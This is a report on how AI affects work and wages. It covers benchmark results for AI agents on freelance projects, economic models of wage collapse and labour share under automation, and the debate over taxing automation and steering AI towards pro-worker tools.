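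Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that innovation only recombines very small "atomistic" tasks that already exist. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, recently became a job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before. An AI system that had mastered every small task could therefore do new jobs as soon as they appeared. However, a system may manage most of the steps in a job and still fail to produce a usable result.

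### How fast AI is catching up

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 whole projects, most of them past work by professionals on the freelance website Upwork. The projects included animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. The AI received the brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The AI's work passed if it met the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it.

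In October 2025 the best AI agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 13 months, the share of projects that the best AI failed fell from 97.5 to about 59 percent.

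Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the testers added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also set a spending limit of 150 dollars per project for Fable 5, compared with 50 for other models. Export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed every remaining project.

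The share of freelancers that clients would replace depends on what AI costs to use, as well as on its 41.3 percent pass rate. Suppose a client tries AI first on a 200-dollar project and hires a freelancer if it fails. The client avoids the fee 41.3 percent of the time, which saves about 83 dollars per project on average. If running the AI and checking its work costs more than that, hiring the freelancer straight away is cheaper.

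Mazeika and colleagues also left out of the index physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They excluded back-end software because their evaluators could not easily inspect it. The projects come with complete instructions, so the index doesn't test whether AI can find out what a client wants. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

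Tests on ordinary office work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

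All these tests use existing kinds of work, so they don't measure $T$, how long people keep a new task. But they show that AI is quickly getting better at whole projects it has not seen before, and that ability would shorten $T$.

### What people would earn if AI could do everything

In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means that, with enough computing power, AI can do all economically valuable work. The amount of work of type $\omega$ that the economy completes is

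$$X(\omega)=L(\omega)+\frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)},$$

where $L(\omega)$ is human labour, $Q(\omega)$ is the computing power that goes into this work, and $\alpha(\omega)$ is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of labour. This is the task equation from the start of the report with computing as the capital, except that no task is beyond AI.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential to growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes ever more valuable. Bottleneck work might include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay the same size without holding back the rest of the economy or becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests that it includes hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

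As computing power grows, AI comes to do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Computing power then sets an upper limit on wages:

$$W(s)\le A\,C(s).$$

$C(s)$ is the computing needed to replace an hour of work by someone with skill $s$ in the task they can do that requires the most computing. $A$ is the output that one more unit of computing would add to the economy. If replacing an hour of an engineer's work takes 100 units, and each unit could produce 30 cents' worth of output elsewhere, no firm will pay the engineer more than 30 dollars an hour. The engineer still earns something because the firm would have to take those 100 units from another use.

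More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower this limit. If better software halves the computing needed for every task, each unit of computing produces twice as much, and the limit stays at 30 dollars. If it halves the computing needed for engineering alone, the limit on engineers' pay falls by nearly half.

Labour's share of income shrinks because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't. Suppose it would take 1 million units of computing to replace all workers, and data centres have 1 million units. Workers then receive half of all income. When data centres have 99 million units, output is 50 times as large and workers receive 1 percent of it, though each worker earns as much as before.

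Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. His proof uses a thought experiment in which a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they could produce what such a group produced before AI existed. In a competitive economy, workers are paid the value of the output that everyone else would lose if they left. If that were less than they could produce in the zone, moving them there would raise total output, but in a competitive economy all such gains have already been made. The result applies to workers as a group, so people with some skills can still earn less than they did before AGI.

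### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh reach a more pessimistic conclusion for some cases. In their model, more complex tasks require more computing to automate, and machines can perform more complex tasks each year. Automation at first raises wages, because it puts plentiful capital to use in more tasks. Later it lowers them, because workers have to compete for the few tasks that are left. More capital pushes wages back up, so the outcome depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to the pace of automation.

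They define a unit of capital so that it does as much work as a unit of labour in any task machines can perform. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L}>\frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi},$$

where $\Phi$ is the fraction of tasks that machines can perform. Their simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and machines performing 61 percent of tasks. Without more capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could perform 82 percent. From then on, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

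Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They grow by about 2 percent a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves many harder tasks to people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

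In the last scenario, people keep some tasks for technical, legal or cultural reasons, and capital eventually becomes plentiful enough to make their labour scarce again. Physical work could provide these tasks if AI automates office work first. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, employment moves from cognitive occupations to all others, where wages grow faster than they would without AI.

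Wage growth is harder to sustain than the table suggests. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. This assumes the economy eventually saves and invests 56 percent of its output. If it saved and invested a quarter, the same formula would put the limit at 2.5 percent a year. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of how fast automation could safely go.

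The outlook for wages is worse when land, minerals and other resources are in fixed supply. If these resources receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even when automation continues at its slow historical pace, because the fixed supply slows the growth of capital.

Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after full automation. In their model, an economy with no automation would also pay 0.5. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which nothing is automated, and by that standard the workers in the simulation lose nothing, although they do lose what they had gained from working alongside machines.

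*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), makes this objection in general terms, arguing that it is unclear whether workers would gain from full automation if it starts from today's partly automated economy. It adds that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources weaken the proof, since people in a zone without AI would have to compete for land and energy. But he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

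Faster science could raise wages in both models. If AI does research, each worker and each unit of computing becomes more productive over time. In Restrepo's version, wages then grow as fast as technology, but output grows faster because computing power is also expanding. If technology improves by 5 percent a year and computing power grows by 10 percent, wages grow by about 5 percent and output by about 15 percent. The labour share still goes to zero, so most people would depend on wages that make up a shrinking share of a much larger economy, unless they also owned some of the computing power.

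### What could keep people in work

Comparative advantage protects employment but not wages. Even if AI is better than people at everything, a data centre that is answering customers can't design medicines at the same time, so there is still work for people to do. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people trading with ants, if ants could do anything useful. Restrepo shows that people can't keep some essential work to themselves indefinitely, as each country does in the usual two-country example of comparative advantage. The amount of work AI does would keep growing while the amount people do stayed fixed, and the economy needs both. AI therefore enters the human tasks too, and its cost limits what people can charge. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 5 units of computing at 30 cents each, the job pays at most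 1.50 dollars an hour. Few people would take it, and a minimum wage would rule it out.

Work that customers value because a person does it could protect both employment and wages. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort and struggle spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that this applies as widely as people think, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch.

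How much such work pays depends on whether people want more of it as they grow richer. Suppose output is 1,000 billion dollars, workers receive 600 billion, and customers spend 100 billion on services that only people can provide. If output grows tenfold and customers still spend a tenth of their income on these services, workers earn 1,000 billion from them alone, more than all wages today. If customers want no more of these services, spending on them stays at 100 billion. Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, which favours the first case as long as people do most of that work.

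Legal responsibility protects jobs only where the law requires a person, and only as many jobs as it takes to meet that requirement. If a doctor has to sign every report but can check 100 AI-written ones in the time it took to write 20, hospitals need a fifth as many doctors for the same number of reports. Those who remain may be well paid, because nobody without a licence can compete with them. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might keep for people even if machines could do it, such as that of judges, priests and lawmakers. In their model, enough such jobs keep wages growing, but the economy gives up nearly all the output that full automation would eventually have made possible. They also expect pressure to let machines do some of these jobs. For example, if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend leaving cases to people.

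Slow adoption only delays the outcome. Thompson and colleagues argue that AI would at first cost far more than people for many tasks, and that improvements in chips have slowed. They cite an estimate by Maja Svanberg and colleagues that employing people would remain cheaper for decades in some tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But at that rate, a machine that costs a thousand times as much as a worker would become cheaper within ten years. Costs may fall faster for language models. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, or roughly a tripling every year.

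The effect on wages depends on what is delaying automation. Restrepo finds that if AI can already do a task but computing is too scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages keep rising, though wages for particular skills fall for a time. If computing is plentiful but AI cannot yet do the task, a breakthrough can cut wages suddenly. The largest drop comes when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with a certain skill could do, because their pay then falls at once to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

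Both price and ability seem to limit AI's use at present. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than the model it replaced. Even so, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that many tasks don't justify its price. For the work at Epoch, the models weren't capable enough. Pay may therefore decline gradually for workers whose tasks AI can already do, but at too high a price, while workers whose tasks it can't yet do could keep their present pay until it suddenly falls.

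## Can AI be steered towards creating tasks instead of automating them?

Governments can influence which AI tools firms build and buy, through taxes, research grants and their own spending on services such as health care. Predicting whether a particular tool will create or remove work is much harder. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets produce too little AI that creates new tasks, and that governments should correct this. Critics doubt that officials could pick the right tools, and some economists would rather help displaced workers directly.

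### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is the know-how for particular tasks, and it earns high pay only if it is both needed and scarce. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both prevent collisions, but controllers need years of training and crossing guards at most three days.

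They then sort technologies into five kinds.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electrician swaps a hand-held cable stripper for an electric one | May rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | The electric stripper becomes lighter and faster | May rise or fall | About the same |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
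| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | May rise or fall |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan and install them | Rises | Rises |

Better tools have an uncertain effect on pay because they can lower the price of the work, as in the clerks example. Expertise-levelling technology helps some workers at the expense of others. Suppose 100 specialists earn 80,000 dollars each, and a new tool lets 300 assistants, who earn 40,000, do the same work. If everyone then earns 55,000, total pay rises by 10 percent, although each specialist's pay falls by nearly a third. If everyone earns 48,000, the assistants still gain, but total pay falls by 4 percent.

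Task-creating technology raises demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so the people who acquire it don't push down the pay of existing experts. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore regard task-creating technology as the only kind that always favours workers.

That is true of workers on average, but not of every group. In the earlier example where clerks received all the new tasks, other workers' pay fell by about 1.3 percent. New work can also pay badly. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. These jobs paid little because so many people could do them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider them closer to an expansion of existing work than to new work. But if badly paid new work doesn't count as new, the claim that new tasks raise the value of expertise becomes partly true by definition.

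### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is 79,000 dollars a year. They need vocational training and federal certification, or must work under someone who has it. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that could help maintain and repair aircraft or spacecraft.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified worker through each step of a repair. The airline no longer needs a trained mechanic, so it has no reason to pay a mechanic's wage. Pay would fall even if cheaper repairs led airlines to hire more people.

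The AMT Assistant, a tool for aviation maintenance technicians, leaves the decisions to the mechanic. The mechanic uploads photographs and readings, and the software recommends tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases for training. Mechanics can deal with rare faults that they could not have diagnosed before. But junior mechanics can also do work that airlines used to reserve for senior ones, which may lower senior mechanics' pay. This makes it partly an expertise-levelling tool, like the customer-support assistant that helped the least skilled agents most.

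AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job. Almost nobody does this work yet, so newcomers don't take work from anyone. This is the only tool that Acemoglu and colleagues call unequivocally pro-worker, and they accept that such tools may be rare. Its benefit also depends on growth in spaceflight, because the increase in launches creates the new tasks and the software only prepares people for them.

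Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, already uses something like the AMT Assistant. A technician enters photographs and details of a faulty machine, and a language model compares them with a database of past problems and suggests what to try next. The tool also drafts maintenance reports, which engineers used to write by hand from sensor data, and translates them for clients. The engineers check and correct the drafts, and producing a report is said to take half as long as before.

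Acemoglu and colleagues expect Schneider's tool to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no data on its effect on wages. Halving the time a report takes speeds up an existing task. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the tool also creates new tasks by letting users take on harder assignments, but other experts may already have been doing these.

Their clearest evidence that AI has helped workers comes from a Chinese delivery platform. Drivers have to phone customers to get into buildings, so those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turns typed messages into speech and replies into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired drivers, who tended to be more experienced, then did better than the others. The tool made their existing skills more useful, although delivering food was not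 a new task.

### Why firms might automate too much

Firms may automate too much if workers earn more than they could elsewhere, as in the earlier example of a wage of 25 dollars and an alternative worth 18. Managers can even have reason to buy a machine that makes the firm less productive. Suppose a product yields 10 million dollars a year after normal pay, and workers with specialised knowledge receive 3 million of that as extra pay. A machine that makes these workers replaceable lowers the total to 9 million but cuts their extra pay to 1 million. Shareholders then get 8 million instead of 7 million, so the firm buys the machine.

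Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums. They also suggest that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it.

Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. If most customers want to cut costs, software that replaces staff is easier to sell. Large AI companies have already built their products and sales teams around automation, and start-ups often hope to sell their tools, or themselves, to those companies. These choices create path dependence, in which earlier decisions make some later ones cheaper than others. Speakers at a panel described by MIT Sloan warned that an AI system's design becomes much harder to change after firms have widely adopted it.

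Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the aim of building machines that surpass all human abilities. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider proposed a different aim in 1960, a close partnership between people and computers. Acemoglu told the news site Axios that the AI community never adopted such ideas and that a "replacing humans agenda" took hold (*Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, 2026).

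In their 2019 paper on automation and new tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that US taxes favour equipment over employment. They also thought that declining government support for research discouraged long-term projects, which puts new tasks at a disadvantage because they take longer to produce results than automation does. Both could be reasons why reinstatement slowed after 1987. Another could be that useful new tasks had become harder to invent.

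There are reasons to expect AI to cause excessive automation, but there is less evidence that it does. Acemoglu and colleagues call their assessment informal and accept that pro-worker AI might be less profitable or not yet feasible. In the abstract of their Brookings edition, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the working-paper edition they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

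### How US taxes treat people and machines

Taxes can make automation profitable for a firm even when it wastes resources. Suppose a firm pays 30 dollars for an hour of work, of which 9 goes in tax, and the worker would not work for less than the remaining 21. A machine can do the same work for 27 dollars, including 50 cents of tax. The firm saves 3 dollars by using it, but the government loses 8.50 in revenue. Society is 5.50 worse off, because the machine uses 26.50 of resources to free time worth 21.

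*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The tax rate on returns from equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half the fall came from rules that let firms deduct more of the cost of equipment sooner.

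In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent for labour and 27 percent for capital. Moving to those rates from the 2010s rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4 percent. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption, partly because people who work more give up free time.

A tax law passed in 2025 lets firms deduct the full cost of most equipment at once. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates the rate on companies' new investment at 3.3 percent for equipment and 1.8 percent for software. The rate for research and development is −47 percent, which is a subsidy, but developers of task-creating tools can claim it too. The rate on companies' investment in training their own staff is also 1.8 percent, so any tax bias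 against employing people comes mainly from taxes on wages.

Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, denies that there is a bias. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) argues that firms deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so letting them do the same for machines is equal treatment. Michel adds that payroll taxes mostly reduce workers' take-home pay instead of raising firms' labour costs. This is a good objection if people work the same amount whatever they take home. But if lower pay leads some of them to stop working, as in the example above, the tax does distort the firm's choice. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people work 0.7 percent more when the share of pay they keep rises by 1 percent.

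The results also depend on how readily savers supply capital when its after-tax return rises. Acemoglu and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.65. Eric Zwick, who commented on the paper, cited estimates between 6 and 14, and Robert Hall suggested that the best tax on capital would be about 10 percent if its supply were unlimited. By that standard, the rate in the 2010s was about right and today's rates are too low, though the old and new rates come from different methods. Restrepo replied that the gains in employment and welfare remain with higher elasticities.

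Zwick also pointed to evidence that cheaper equipment can help workers. Firms that bought more equipment because of faster tax deductions increased their wage bills, so the productivity effect may have been larger than the displacement effect. Another study found that such firms employed more skilled workers but fewer unskilled ones.

### How policy could change a firm's choice

Tax reform would directly change the cost comparison. If the tax on the worker in the example fell from 9 to 5 dollars, an hour of work would cost the firm 26 dollars, less than the machine, and the worker would keep the job.

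If the government can't change taxes on labour and capital, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an extra tax on automation in tasks where machines are only slightly cheaper than people. They estimate that the best rate would be about 10 percent, so firms would automate a task only if it saved them more than that. This would raise employment by 1.1 percent and reduce productivity only slightly, because it would stop only the least useful automation. Industrial robots, which save about 30 percent, would still be worth buying. Unlike a tax on all robots, this tax is meant to leave alone the tasks that are well suited to machines.

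A tax on computing power would be less precise, because it would raise the cost of the AMT Assistant as well as the Automator. Michel reports that Simon Johnson has called such a tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation, but Michel expects it to push AI development abroad. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, think taxes will have to shift away from labour, but they want governments to distinguish AI services for final use from investment in productive capital.

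Governments have more influence over health care and education, because they pay for much of both. US government insurance programmes spent 2.1 trillion dollars on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 percent of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that public insurers could pay for treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. A clinic would then earn money by giving nurses more to do. Schools could buy software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil instead of software that replaces teaching.

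The US government has influenced the adoption of a technology before. About 10 percent of American hospitals kept electronic health records before a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage their use, and nearly all did within a decade. This shows that the government can speed up the adoption of a technology, but not that it can select technologies for their effect on jobs.

Research grants could pay for work that firms neglect, such as studying how to design AI that improves people's decisions. The US government spent close to 3 billion dollars a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider enough to make a difference. That is a small amount compared with total AI spending, which reaches 1.4 trillion dollars in 2027 in one optimistic scenario quoted by Michel. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest prize competitions, which let officials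 set a goal without choosing the product in advance.

A stronger voice for workers would make it harder for firms to choose tools merely to weaken their staff's bargaining position. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI that could write the stories, partly through a long strike in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues also want safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring and the use of untested AI where it could put workers at risk.

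Legal protection for workers' expertise would raise the cost of copying it. Firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' work, though few people would willingly train their replacement. If firms had to pay for that work to be used in training, automation would save them less. But tools that help workers would cost more too, since Schneider's assistant also learned from cases that experienced electricians had documented.

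Acemoglu and colleagues also propose hiring AI experts into government and enforcing competition law more strictly, so that start-ups depend less on large AI companies. They would loosen professional licensing so that nurses with AI tools can do more of what doctors do. That would help nurses and patients, but it would make doctors' expertise less scarce, which partly conflicts with the aim of making expertise more valuable.

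### Would steering work?

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that the definition of "pro-worker" contains the same tension, because expanding people's abilities makes those abilities less scarce. Universal schooling reduced the advantage of people who could already read and write, yet people don't call it bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call levelling mixed rather than bad, but Gans's example shows that a mixed effect is a poor reason to withhold support.

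Automation also makes products cheaper for everyone who buys them, including workers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this, and point out that people with diabetes can now measure their own blood sugar, which once took an expert. They want both automation and collaboration, but object to automation that saves little, since buyers would lose little without it. To act on this objection, officials would have to recognise such automation in advance.

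Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the tax paper, doubted that they could. Driverless lorries, for example, could create new markets and more local delivery jobs if they made long-distance transport much cheaper, even though they might seem to save little while displacing many drivers. Katz and Zwick both expected firms to relabel their equipment to avoid an automation tax. Acemoglu agreed that the tax's practicality needed more thought, and said that lower payroll taxes and smaller subsidies for capital would also help.

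The same tool can have opposite effects on different people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one worker's task can help others do theirs, so whose tasks a technology automates matters more than whether it automates any. Ride-hailing apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable and opened the job to many others. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 to 780,000, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. In 2025, Acemoglu and two co-authors gave ride-hailing as an example of new tasks, but in 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues declined to call it pro-worker. If specialists can't settle whether a technology is pro-worker years after it has spread, officials are unlikely to be able to do so beforehand.

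Employers can also use similar software in different ways. One AI assistant in the Pacific Northwest advises cleaners on their work and checks whether they have finished it. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little as technology and mainly in what the employer wants from them. A grant to the developer would not control how employers use the software, but rules on monitoring might.

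A firm or country that limits automation may lose business to rivals. Katz cited a study of France in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others. As described earlier, French firms that bought robots grew partly by taking business from rivals, and if those rivals are abroad, some of the lost jobs are abroad too. This is a strong objection to taxing automation in industries that export. It matters less for hospitals and schools, which mostly serve people nearby.

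Many economists would therefore let firms choose their technology and help workers who lose out. Katz favours wage subsidies and training for people at risk of displacement. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, recommends education, competition and stronger safety nets in *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), arguing that planners know too little to pick technologies. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also prefers targeted workforce policies to sweeping intervention.

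Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo answer that helping workers after firms automate too much does not recover the waste. In the tax example, society would still be 5.50 dollars poorer for each hour of automated work after compensating the worker. Wage subsidies both compensate workers and, like lower payroll taxes, make them cheaper to employ. They therefore discourage automation that saves little, and officials don't have to judge any particular machine. This makes them the easiest form of steering to defend, although they don't directly lead anyone to invent new tasks.

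Some firms see no point in building tools for workers if AI will soon do everything. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is probably distant, that nobody should treat it as certain, and that AI works better as a partner than as a replacement because it still makes mistakes. The last argument has weakened since they published it in February 2026, because the best AI's pass rate on freelance projects rose to 41 percent by November. If AI also learns new tasks sooner, steering it towards creating them will achieve less, because new tasks support the labour share only while people do them.
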